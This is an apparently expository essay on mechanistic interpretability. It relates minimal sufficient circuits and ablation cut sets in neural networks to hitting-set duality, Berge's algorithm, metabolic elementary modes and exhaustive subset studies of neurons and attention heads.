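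Other fields use the same mathematics. In fault diagnosis, each failed operation of a machine gives a set of parts involved, and a diagnosis has to include at least one part from each set. A closer parallel is the study of "sufficient reasons", sets of input features whose values are enough to determine a model's prediction. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that the minimal sufficient reasons in a decision tree are exactly the minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph derived from the tree. Monotonicity is guaranteed there, since fixing more features can never make a determined prediction uncertain.

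Hadad and colleagues applied the idea from this work on explanations to neural circuits. They define a "blocking set" as a set of components whose removal from any circuit makes that circuit fail. They prove that, under a monotone test, the blocking sets are exactly the cut sets, meaning the sets whose ablation from the full model makes it fail. They also prove that the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest circuit, and that the smallest hitting set of all the circuits is a smallest blocking set. This theorem covers only the smallest sets, but the argument in the previous section covers every minimal set.

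They use the theorem to look for the smallest circuit. Their algorithm ablates single components from the full model, then pairs, then larger sets, and records each set whose ablation stops the behaviour. After each round, it computes the smallest set that shares a component with every recorded set and tests whether that set is sufficient. In the five-component example, it would record nothing in the first two rounds and both cuts in the third. It would then compute {e}, which would pass the sufficiency test.

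Even an unfinished search for cuts gives a lower bound on circuit size. Every circuit must contain at least one component from each cut found so far, so the smallest circuit cannot be smaller than the smallest set that does this. Hadad and colleagues checked this on 50 images of handwritten digits, with cuts of up to three neurons. No circuit fell below the bound, and some circuits from the greedy search matched it exactly, so they were the smallest possible.

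### Berge's algorithm

The method that Haus and colleagues adopted comes from the mathematician Claude Berge. It reads the minimal sufficient subnetworks one at a time and keeps a list of candidates, which are the minimal hitting sets of everything read so far. For each new subnetwork, it does the following:

1. Keep every candidate that already hits the new subnetwork.
2. Replace every other candidate with several copies, each with one component of the new subnetwork added.
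3. Delete any candidate that contains another candidate.

Here is the algorithm on the five-component example:

| Subnetwork read | Candidates kept | New candidates | Deleted | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | none | {a}, {c} | none | {a}, {c} |
| {a, d} | {a} | {a, c}, {c, d} | {a, c} | {a}, {c, d} |
| {b, c} | {c, d} | {a, b}, {a, c} | none | {a, b}, {a, c}, {c, d} |
| {b, d} | {a, b}, {c, d} | {a, b, c}, {a, c, d} | both new ones | {a, b}, {c, d} |
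| {e} | none | {a, b, e}, {c, d, e} | none | {a, b, e}, {c, d, e} |

On the second line, for example, the algorithm keeps {a} because it hits {a, d}. It extends {c}, which does not hit {a, d}, to {a, c} and {c, d}, then deletes {a, c} because {a} alone is enough.

The algorithm finds every minimal hitting set. Any set that hits all the subnetworks read so far also hits all but the latest, so it must contain a candidate from the previous list. That candidate either already hits the latest subnetwork or needs one more component to do so, and the algorithm tries every component that would work.

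A researcher who had missed {e} would stop at the fourth line of the table and conclude that ablating a and b is enough, but e would still produce the behaviour. An incomplete list of subnetworks can therefore give cuts that are too small. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Running the algorithm on the two cuts instead returns the five subnetworks. The first cut, {a, b, e}, gives the candidates {a}, {b} and {e}. The algorithm keeps {e}, which already hits the second cut, {c, d, e}, and extends {a} and {b] with each of c, d and e. It then deletes {a, e} and {b, e} because they contain {e}.

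The order of reading changes how much the algorithm has to store, but not the final list. If it reads {a, c} and then {b, d}, it holds four candidates at that point instead of two. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona report that for some collections the intermediate lists grow very large in every order.

Haus and colleagues found that the lists stayed manageable on real metabolic networks. For the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose, the 2004 algorithm took about 15 hours and stored up to 902,769 partial cut sets. Berge's algorithm took three and a half minutes and stored at most 1,714 candidates. It also converted the cuts back into modes in about 12 minutes, a task on which the 2004 algorithm ran out of memory. The 2004 algorithm built up its candidates by size, which worked well for cuts because many are small, but elementary modes in these networks are large.

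### What goes wrong without monotonicity

The XOR network used earlier to compare types of minimality has the same pattern of minimal sufficient subnetworks as the five-component example. v1 corresponds to e, v2 and v3 to a and b, and v4 and v5 to c and d. If the duality held, the minimal cuts would be {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}.

Removing any one of the five components breaks the XOR network, so each one alone is a minimal cut set. Converting those cuts back gives one supposedly minimal circuit with all five components, even though v1 alone is sufficient. The search for the smallest circuit would fail in the same way, because after one round of single ablations it would test all five components together and stop when they passed.

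A complete list of sufficient subnetworks still gives reliable cuts when the test is not monotone, because the second half of the first proof never uses monotonicity. A set that hits every minimal sufficient subnetwork leaves none intact, so it stops the behaviour under any test, and further ablations cannot restore the behaviour. In the XOR network, {v1, v2, v3} has this property and {v1} does not. This result follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem about neural networks, but it is useful for language models, whose tests may not be monotone. A list of successful ablations may still give the wrong subnetworks, because an ablation can succeed by upsetting the balance between components instead of by blocking every route.

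Blocking sets, as Hadad and colleagues define them, avoid the problem because removing one must break every circuit, not only the full model. They are the hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subnetworks whether or not the test is monotone. If the test is monotone, a single ablation of the full model is enough to identify one.

### Complete circuits

A sufficient circuit can leave out backups, so some researchers also require circuits to be complete. Wang and colleagues tested for this by ablating a subset K of the circuit C from both C and the full model G. If C is complete, the two should perform about equally well for any choice of K.

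A circuit has too many subsets to check them all, so later researchers often ablate the whole circuit instead and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test. A complete circuit in this sense is a sufficient subnetwork that is also a cut set.

The duality also implies that two complete circuits cannot be disjoint under a monotone test. If C₁ is complete, it is a cut set, so it must intersect every sufficient subnetwork, including any other complete circuit C₂. Finding two disjoint complete circuits would therefore prove that the test was not monotone.

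Completeness does not make the circuit unique, though. The five-component example has two minimal complete circuits, {a, b, e} and {c, d, e}, which share only e. In {a, b, e}, component e produces the behaviour on its own. Components a and b can complete only the first step, but they belong to the circuit because leaving either one out would give the rest of the model a working route.

The original criterion gives a unique answer if it is restated as a yes-or-no condition, where for every K, C without K passes exactly when G without K passes. Under a monotone test, the smallest circuit that meets this condition is the union of all the minimal sufficient subnetworks. Suppose that C leaves out some component of a minimal sufficient subnetwork S, and let K be everything in C that is not in S. Then C without K is only part of S, so it fails, while G without K still contains all of S, so it passes.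 The union meets the condition because every minimal sufficient subnetwork that remains in G after K is removed also remains in the union.

This derivation gives one sense in which "the circuit" is well defined, but the union can be large. It contains all five components in the example, and it could include much of the network in a model with many alternative routes.

Chen, Yang and colleagues describe sufficiency and completeness in terms of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The smallest set of edges that best preserves the behaviour contains every edge into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal does the most damage contains every edge into an OR gate but only one into each AND gate. Both sets contain every edge into an ADDER gate. The analysis assumes that each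 gate connects directly to the output.

This is the same duality, since swapping "and" with "or" turns working subnetworks into cuts. ADDER gates fit this pattern less neatly, because a yes-or-no test turns them into AND or OR gates, depending on the threshold. If two inputs each contribute half of a score, both are necessary at a threshold of 90% (AND), but either is sufficient at 40% (OR).

The gates also help explain why circuit searches tend to miss backups. Most methods start from a normal run and replace activations with values from an altered input, which Chen, Yang and colleagues call noising. If an OR gate has two working inputs, replacing one has little effect, so the search may discard that input. Denoising starts from the altered input and restores normal activations. It finds every input to an OR gate, since restoring any one of them is enough, but it can miss inputs to an AND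 gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. If one search is stricter than the other, this method misclassifies some ADDER edges. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task required.

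### Components that matter only in combination

By the duality, a single component is a cut set exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient subnetwork. The components in the intersection of these subnetworks are the essential components, and under a monotone test they are the only ones that single ablations can identify. The five-component example has no essential components.

Haus and colleagues use the same fact to shorten the computation. They store the modes as a table with a row for each mode and a column for each reaction, with a 1 wherever the mode uses the reaction. A column of all ones is a one-element cut, so they set it aside before running Berge's algorithm. They also merge identical columns, which belong to reactions that always appear in the same modes. These steps reduced the glucose problem from 105 columns to 34, mostly by setting aside one-element cuts.

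For the remaining components, *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis* (Imielinski and Belta, 2008) defines a graded version of essentiality. A reaction is k-essential if it belongs to a minimal cut set of size k, so a 1-essential reaction is essential in the ordinary sense. A reaction can be k-essential for several values of k. In the five-component example, every component is 3-essential.

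Applied to neural networks, the definition separates redundant components from irrelevant ones. Under a monotone test, every component of a minimal sufficient subnetwork S is k-essential for some k. Each must belong to a minimal cut that contains no other component of S, because otherwise S would remain sufficient without it and would not be minimal. A backup head can therefore belong to a minimal cut even if ablating it alone has no effect, while a component that is in no minimal sufficient subnetwork belongs to no minimal cut. This result is also derived here, since Imielinski and Belta discuss only metabolism.

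k can be large. In a model of *E. coli* with every nutrient available, 11,218 of the 11,706 minimal cut sets found for growth contained at least five reactions. The search method favours large cuts, so the true share may be lower, but a researcher testing only single and double knockouts would have found none of those 11,218. The same limit would apply to circuits, where testing every set of five components would take about 481 million tests for the attention heads of GPT-2 small alone.

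### Which biological results carry over

The hitting-set part of the biological theory applies to neural networks whenever the test is monotone. It requires only a finite list of components and a rule for which sets pass, so Berge's algorithm works equally well on reactions and attention heads.

Results that depend on the flow equation Nr = 0 do not transfer. For example, biologists can find cuts without listing the modes by building a "dual" network from the transposed stoichiometric matrix. Klamt and colleagues point out that this method relies on a duality from linear algebra rather than the one from hitting sets.

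Signalling networks are a closer biological analogue. In them, proteins and other molecules activate or inhibit one another to carry a signal, for example from a receptor on a cell's surface to a gene. These interactions follow logical rules, so no flow has to balance.

*Elementary signaling modes predict the essentiality of signal transduction network components* (Wang and Albert, 2011) defines an elementary signalling mode for these networks as a minimal set of components that can carry the signal from input to output, so removing any member stops the set from doing so. This is almost the definition of a minimal sufficient subnetwork.

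An ordinary diagram of a signalling network does not show whether a component needs all of its inputs or only one, so Wang and Albert add two kinds of node. A composite node stands for inputs that must act together, and a complementary node stands for the absence of an inhibitor. For example, if protein C becomes active only when protein B is present and protein A is absent, the expanded diagram has a composite node that leads to C and has two inputs, B and "not A". If either input is missing, the composite node fails.

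To simulate a knockout, they remove a node, then remove every node that has lost its only or last remaining activator, and every composite node that has lost any input. They repeat this until no more nodes fail, then score the original node by the share of signalling modes lost. In the five-component example, removing e destroys one of the five modes and removing a destroys two. By this measure, e is the least important of the five components, although it forms the smallest circuit.

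Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona describe OCSANA, a method that lists the signalling modes between chosen inputs and outputs, computes their minimal hitting sets, and ranks the results as possible combinations of interventions. Researchers in biology can therefore already convert pathways into cut sets without flow equations.

Complementary nodes may also help with components that suppress a behaviour, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Every connection in the expanded diagram is an activation, so activating more nodes can never switch the output off. A test that is not monotone in the original components could become monotone in the expanded set, where "this head is absent" counts as a component. Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model. It would require a logical rule for each component. Wang and Albert took their rules from earlier biological studies, but interpretability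 researchers would have to discover theirs.

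## How many minimal sufficient subnetworks can coexist

The five-component example has five minimal sufficient subnetworks, few enough to list by hand. A real model could have too many for any computer to store. The number of components limits how many there can be, but the actual count depends mostly on how the alternatives combine.

### An upper bound

One minimal sufficient subnetwork cannot contain another, because it would then have a sufficient proper subset and would not be minimal. This is true for any faithfulness test, monotone or not. In 1928 the mathematician Emanuel Sperner proved how large a collection of sets can be if none of them contains another. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k components out of n. For even n, such a collection has at most

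C(n, n/2)

members. (For odd n, round n/2 down.) The limit is 10 for five components, 924 for 12 and 184,756 for 20.

A short proof starts with an empty set and adds the components one at a time in random order. Each set formed this way contains the previous one, so at most one of them can belong to the collection. After k steps, every set of k components is equally likely, so the growing set passes through any particular one with probability 1/C(n, k). The sum of these probabilities over the whole collection therefore cannot exceed 1. Each probability is at least 1/C(n, n/2), because C(n, k) is largest in the middle, so the collection has at most C(n, n/2) members.

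GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so it can have at most about 1.5 × 10⁴² minimal sufficient subnetworks of heads. If none had more than 26 heads, the size of the published IOI circuit, the same proof would lower the limit to C(144, 26), or about 3 × 10²⁸. Both limits are too high to rule out much in practice. The bound also applies to minimal cut sets, since they cannot contain one another either.

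### Long lists of circuits, short lists of cuts

Three invented models, all with monotone tests, show how differently the two lists can behave:

| Model | Components | Minimal sufficient subnetworks | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, three alternatives for each | 30 | 59,049, with 10 components each | 10, with 3 components each |
| Three separate routes of ten components | 30 | 3, with 10 components each | 1,000, with 3 components each |
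| Twelve equal contributors, any six suffice | 12 | 924, with 6 components each | 792, with 7 components each |

In the ten-step model, a minimal circuit contains one of the three alternative components for each step, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal circuits. A minimal cut consists of all three alternatives for one step, so there are ten minimal cuts. In the three-route model, each route needs all ten of its components, so the three routes are the only minimal circuits. A minimal cut consists of one component from each route, so there are 10³ = 1,000 minimal cuts.

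The two models have the same number of components, circuit size and cut size, but the ten-step model has almost 20,000 times as many circuits as the three-route model. There are 4,060 possible sets of three components. Removing one of these sets stops the behaviour in about one case in four in the three-route model, compared with one in 406 in the ten-step model.

Suppose a search in the ten-step model returns three circuits that share no components. They look exactly like the complete list for the three-route model. Berge's algorithm would turn them into 1,000 proposed cuts, of which only ten would work. One can tell the models apart by removing a single component from one of the circuits and trying each of the 20 components in the other two as a replacement. Two of the replacements restore the behaviour in the ten-step model, while none does in the three-route model.

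The twelve-contributor model reaches Sperner's limit. Each component adds the same amount to a score, and the test requires half of the full score, so any six components pass. A cut must remove at least seven, so that no more than five remain. This model has far fewer circuits than the ten-step model, but it is harder to disable because even the smallest cut removes more than half of the network.

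Counting circuits that share no components gives a lower bound on the size of a cut, since the cut must include something from each. The bound is exact for the two 30-component models, where three disjoint circuits exist and three ablations are enough. In the twelve-contributor model, at most two circuits can be disjoint, but the smallest cut has seven components. A researcher who finds two disjoint circuits for a behaviour therefore knows that one ablation will not stop it, but has little idea how many ablations would.

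### Counts in real metabolic networks

In 2002, Steffen Klamt and Jörg Stelling published some of the first counts of elementary modes in metabolic networks. They found between 599 and 507,632 in five models of the bacterium *E. coli*, according to *Estimation of the number of extreme pathways for metabolic networks* (Yeung, Thiele and Palsson, 2007).

Klamt and Stelling also derived an upper bound of C(n, m + 1) on the number of elementary modes in a network with n reactions and m internal metabolites. The steady-state condition gives one equation per metabolite. If a flow used more than m + 1 reactions, these equations would leave at least two independent ways to set the rates, and some combination of them would reduce one reaction's rate to zero. An elementary mode can therefore have at most m + 1 active reactions.

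Gagneur and Klamt (2004), in *Computation of elementary modes*, used versions of the same *E. coli* model to show how fast the count grows. They kept the 89 metabolites and mainly added reactions that let substances into or out of the cell:

| Nutrients available | Reactions | Elementary modes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 106 | 27,100 | 18 seconds |
| Glucose, succinate, glycerol, acetate | 110 | 507,632 | 54 minutes |
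| The same four and aspartate | 112 | 2,450,787 | 26 hours |

Adding six reactions multiplied the number of modes by 90. Gagneur and Klamt note that uptake and excretion reactions increase the count much faster than internal ones, presumably because each new way in or out of the network can combine with many existing routes.

Even so, the counts are far below the theoretical limits. Merging reactions that always operate together reduces the smallest of these networks to 42 reactions. Sperner's theorem limits a network of this size to 5.4 × 10¹¹ modes, and the flow equations give a limit of about 2.5 × 10¹¹, but the network has 27,100. Gagneur and Klamt attribute the gap partly to irreversible reactions, which rule out many combinations, and partly to many metabolites taking part in only a few reactions. Many modes are also much shorter than the maximum length.

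Later programs handled larger lists. Terzer and Stelling (2008), in *Large-scale computation of elementary flux modes with bit pattern trees*, let the *E. coli* model take up six amino acids as well as glucose and found 26,381,168 modes. Allowing at most one amino acid at a time and pooling the results gave only 1,714,691, so over 90% of the modes appeared only when several amino acids were available together. Adding a nutrient differs from adding a test sentence in the neural case, because a nutrient adds reactions, and so components, to the network, while a test sentence adds a condition that every circuit has to meet.

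Listing modes has become much faster. *EColiCore2* reports that a standard desktop computer took under five minutes to list the roughly 3.26 million modes of a reduced *E. coli* model growing on glucose. But the number of modes grows combinatorially with network size, and Buchner and Zanghellini (2021), in *EFMlrs*, still described a complete list for models of a cell's whole metabolism as out of reach.

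We have only estimates for such models. Yeung and colleagues counted extreme pathways, a subset of the elementary modes that is enough to generate every steady flow. Using 52 small models, they fitted a formula that predicts this count from how many other reactions feed into and out of each reaction and how tightly its neighbours are connected. On 16 further models, the formula was usually right to within a factor of ten. It predicts 3 × 10¹⁸ extreme pathways for an *E. coli* model with 904 reactions and 10²⁹ for a human one with 3,311. These are long extrapolations, because the largest model used for the fit had only 174 active reactions.

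In the same study, size alone was a poor predictor of the number of pathways. The models of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* and of a mitochondrion each had 174 active reactions, but the first had 204,412 extreme pathways and the second had 4,209. If dense connections produce many pathways, transformers might have a great many circuits, since their graphs are very densely connected. This is only a suggestion, because a connection in a transformer may not carry anything that the behaviour uses.

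The number of modes also overstates how many different things a cell can do. *Unlocking Elementary Conversion Modes* groups modes by their net effect, which is the nutrients that go in and the products that come out. In a small standard model of *E. coli*, 100,274 modes give 689 minimal conversions. *Flux tope analysis* groups modes by the directions in which reactions run, and sorts more than 3 million modes of the bacterium *M. genitalium* into 672 groups. These shorter lists are more informative about what the cell can do, but the modes in a group are still separate pathways, and a cut has to block every one that leads to the target.

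### A theorem about low-overlap circuits

Researchers have no comparable counts for language models, but Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits, and their experiments found them. Their Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis is that a task in a language model has several structurally different circuits that share few edges and all reproduce the behaviour.

The theorem uses a coarser graph than the experiments, with one edge for each attention head and each MLP. Each edge represents what that unit adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 × (12 + 1) = 156 edges in this graph, compared with 32,491 in the graph used for the experiments.

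The argument begins with addition. Chen and colleagues assume zero ablation and ignore the layers that rescale the residual stream. They also assume that the remaining contributions affect the logits almost linearly. For a circuit C and a prompt x,

logits of C on x = b(x) + sum of J_e(x) over the edges e in C + a small error

Here J_e(x) is the contribution of edge e to the logits, b(x) is a starting point that does not depend on the circuit, and the error is at most η. In the paper, b(x) is the full model's output. Taken literally, that would make an empty circuit as good as the full model, so it makes more sense to treat b(x) as the output with every edge removed. The choice does not affect a comparison between two circuits, because b(x) cancels.

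If two sets of edges have nearly equal sums on every prompt, the two circuits produce nearly equal logits. The theorem assumes that there are two such sets with little overlap, whose sums differ by at most δ. Chen and colleagues measure overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set.

Finally, suppose the full model's preferred token leads every other token by a decision margin of at least γ on every prompt. If a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the preferred token still has the highest logit. For example, if "Mary" leads "John" by 3 points, "Mary" can lose 1.4 and "John" can gain 1.4, and "Mary" still leads by 0.2. Accuracy depends only on which token has the highest logit, so if both circuits stay within this bound, they have exactly the same accuracy as the full model, even though their logits differ.

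This last step requires each circuit to be close to the full model. Two circuits can be close to each other without being close to the full model, since both could give the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues assume that each circuit is close to the full model, so the theorem does not derive faithfulness from the matching sums.

### Do matching sets of edges have to exist?

To support the premise that matching sets exist, Chen and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than boxes, two objects must share a box. The objects are all the circuits with exactly s edges, of which there are C(E, s) in a graph with E edges. Each circuit has a list of D numbers, its summed contributions to every relevant logit on every prompt. If no single contribution exceeds B in size, each number lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into steps of size δ gives at most

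K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

boxes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two circuits in the same box have sums that differ by at most δ everywhere.

They might still be almost the same circuit. To rule this out, let V be the number of circuits whose overlap with a given circuit exceeds the chosen limit. Some box contains at least C(E, s)/K circuits. If this number is greater than 1 + V, that box must contain two circuits whose overlap is within the limit.

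The logic is sound, but the condition is very hard to meet. Chen and colleagues describe the number of boxes as growing polynomially with D, but D is the exponent, so the growth is exponential. K is always at least 2ᴰ, while a graph with 156 edges has fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. The guarantee therefore no longer applies once D reaches 156, which takes 78 sentences with two logits per sentence, one for each name.

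Requiring low overlap makes the limit much tighter. Suppose each circuit keeps 15 of the 156 edges, two circuits may overlap by at most 20%, and δ is set generously at three times the largest contribution any single edge can make. Each number then has 11 possible values. The condition holds for D = 2 and fails for D = 3, so it covers the two names in a single sentence. This calculation follows from the published condition but is not in the paper.

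The argument would still fail for the model's complete output if we used the finer graph. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a single prompt already produces more output values than the graph has edges. The contributions also wouldn't add up as simply, because many of those edges lead into other heads rather than to the output.

Low-overlap circuits may still be common. The counting argument treats the contributions as arbitrary numbers, but real heads may do similar work on every sentence, which would put many circuits into a few boxes. Matching circuits would then be common because the model is redundant, rather than because there are so many combinations.

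The linearity assumption is also doubtful. It is most plausible for small changes, but isolating a sparse circuit means removing most of the model. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the backup heads changed their behaviour, which would not have happened if contributions simply added up.

Finally, the theorem does not show that either circuit is minimal, and without minimality a low overlap can be misleading. Two circuits might share the three edges that produce the behaviour, while each also has 50 useless edges that the other lacks. Their overlap would be 3/103, or about 3%, even though the mechanism is the same. The two IOI subnetworks that Chen and colleagues found have an overlap of 4.1% but share 96 edges.

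### Distinct mechanisms or coincidences of addition

Suppose that on one sentence head p adds 5 points to the logit difference, q adds 3 and r adds 2. The sets {p} and {q, r} then give the same total. On the next sentence, the three heads might add 4, 1 and −2, so the totals would be 4 and −1. Such coincidences are easy to find on a few prompts but unlikely to hold over many, so testing both circuits on sentences not used in the search is a good way to detect them.

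However, two circuits that both succeed on new sentences may still work the same way. In the twelve-contributor model, every set of six works on every input, but all 924 circuits do so by adding up equal contributions, so it would be odd to describe them as 924 mechanisms.

The count in that model also depends on the test, even though the model computes the same sum each time. Suppose the score is a logit difference that is zero when all twelve components are removed. If the test only requires the right name to have the higher logit, any single component is sufficient, so there are 12 circuits and the only minimal cut is all twelve components. If the test requires 50% of the full score, a circuit needs six components, which gives 924 circuits. At 90%, a circuit needs eleven components, which gives 12 circuits again, but each of the 66 pairs of components is now a minimal cut. At 100%, the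 only circuit is the whole model.

Accuracy is therefore a particularly permissive measure. Two circuits can both have perfect accuracy with quite different sums, as long as each favours the right name, so the near-match that the theorem describes isn't required. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from one search method overlapped considerably more when they had to match the model's full output distribution than when they only had to get the task right.

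The ten-step model is harder to classify. Its 59,049 circuits all follow the same sequence of steps, so they could count as one mechanism with interchangeable parts, or as several if the three alternatives for a step solved it by different methods. The list of sufficient sets is the same either way, so to decide, researchers would have to examine what each component computes, as Wang and colleagues did when they sorted the heads of the IOI circuit into classes by function.

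## Counting by testing every subset

A circuit search may miss some of the sets that qualify. If there are few enough components, researchers can get an exact count by testing every subset. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets. Ten components have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Exhaustive studies therefore use either a tiny network or a dozen or so components from a larger one.

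The three main studies of this kind count different things. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for subnetworks that reproduce what a tiny network does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for neurons in a language model that change its answer when overwritten. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry the answer from one prompt into another.

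| Study | Components | Sets tested | A set counts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Parts of a small MLP | All | It reproduces the network's output on its own |
| Yavuz | 12 neurons in a language model | 4,096 per question | Overwriting it changes which answer the model prefers |
| He and colleagues | 14 attention heads | 16,384 per model | Swapping in its outputs from another prompt brings that prompt's answer along |

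### Every subnetwork of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A function of two inputs, such as XOR, has four possible input pairs, so testing a subnetwork completely takes four runs. The subnetworks are also few enough to list. For example, an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, and therefore 262,144 sets of connections.

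They tried two strategies from interpretability research. One finds a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. The other starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for a part of the network that implements it. Neither strategy led to a single explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

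One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden neurons, one active when at least one input is 1 and the other active only when both are. The output neuron is active when the first hidden neuron is on and the second is off. Its function could be described as "first and not second" or as "exactly one of the two hidden neurons is on". These descriptions disagree only when the second neuron is on and the first is off, which never happens. A circuit with ten neurons that can each be described in two such ways has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations. They all describe the same components, so this ambiguity does not affect which ablations stop the behaviour.

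Having several perfect circuits matters more for ablation, but counting them can exaggerate the number of routes. Under a monotone test, every set that contains a sufficient circuit also passes. If the 18-connection network had just one minimal circuit, with nine connections, 2⁹ = 512 sets would pass. Many of these would not contain one another, since one might add a useless connection x and another a useless connection y. To count the routes, one has to keep only the minimal sets. In the XOR network that Hadad and colleagues use to compare types of minimality, only five of the passing sets are minimal.

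The same caution applies to *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up that varied the size and training of small MLPs on Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Some of this increase could come from neurons that do nothing, because each one doubles the number of passing sets without adding a route. Training methods that encourage sparsity, including L1 regularisation (which pushes many weights to zero), were only weakly correlated with uniqueness.

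Task complexity strongly predicted non-uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. A network can therefore have many circuits but only one causal pathway.

Another follow-up tried to choose among the perfect circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in a 2026 forum series, studied a small MLP trained on XOR. It used pairs of runs, one on a normal input and one on an altered input, and exchanged activations between them in four ways:

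- **Sufficiency:** put the circuit's normal activations into the altered run, and see whether the normal output returns.
- **Necessity:** put the circuit's altered activations into the normal run, and see whether the normal output disappears.
- **Completeness:** put the normal activations of everything outside the circuit into the altered run. If the normal output returns, the circuit is incomplete.
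- **Independence:** put the altered activations of everything outside the circuit into the normal run, and see whether the normal output survives.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence. The candidates differed in the influence of the rest of the network, which a test of the circuit alone does not measure.

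The winning set of neurons was unique, but several sets of connections among those neurons tied on all four scores, and some of these sets did not contain one another. Whether this network has one best circuit therefore depends on whether the components are neurons or connections. The experiment covers only one network and four inputs, so it doesn't show that requiring completeness would leave a single best circuit in other networks. It does not in the five-component example, which has two minimal complete circuits.

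### Sets of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the answer changed to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. The group mattered, but the demonstration did not establish whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether removing a different group would also have changed the answer.

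Yavuz studied this question in three smaller models using two-step riddles. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz started with 20 such riddles and kept, for each model, those it answered with a clear enough preference: 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons with large effects and overwrote them with their activations from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The metric was the margin, meaning the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". A set of neurons flips the answer if overwriting it makes the margin negative. The full groups flipped most answers, and random groups of 12 never flipped any. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group:

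| Model | Riddles flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping set, by riddle | Riddles with two disjoint flipping sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping the answer never required the full group. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest sets that flipped it had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models.

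Flipping sets are closer to cut sets than to circuits, because the rest of the model runs normally and the test is whether interfering with a few neurons stops the original answer. Two disjoint cuts are separate weak points, since under a monotone test every sufficient subnetwork must contain something from each cut. The disjoint pairs in the table are therefore evidence that there are several ways to break the answer, but they do not establish that the model has several ways to produce it, as two disjoint circuits would.

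These sets are not pure cuts either, because overwriting the neurons also brings in information about Simba. Overwriting all 12 neurons raised the first-step answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. A set could therefore flip the answer by promoting "Simba" while leaving the route to "Scar" partly intact. Using activations from an unrelated riddle also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model, which suggests that much of the effect is general disruption.

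The number of alternatives seems to depend on how strongly the model originally preferred the right answer. Among the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, disjoint flipping sets existed in 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this analysis exploratory. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, and the low-margin riddles may differ from the rest in other ways.

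Addition can explain part of this pattern, but not all the disjoint pairs. If the neurons' effects added up, two disjoint sets would each have to remove more than the whole margin, so the 12 neurons together would need a total effect of more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. In the Llama model, however, the full group lowered the margin by a median of 1.89 times its original size. The reduction can therefore have exceeded twice the margin in at most five of the 11 riddles, yet seven had disjoint pairs. The neurons' effects must overlap, and Yavuz found that sets on average achieved less than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

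Yavuz first checked minimality by removing one neuron at a time. A later version of the check required that no proper subset flip the answer, because the effects may not be monotone. The sets are still minimal only among the 12 selected neurons. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz also identified the disjoint pairs from the margin alone, without checking that each set makes the model write the other answer.

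### When the ablation creates the circuit

Another experiment in the same study shows how much a count can depend on the replacement values. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it.

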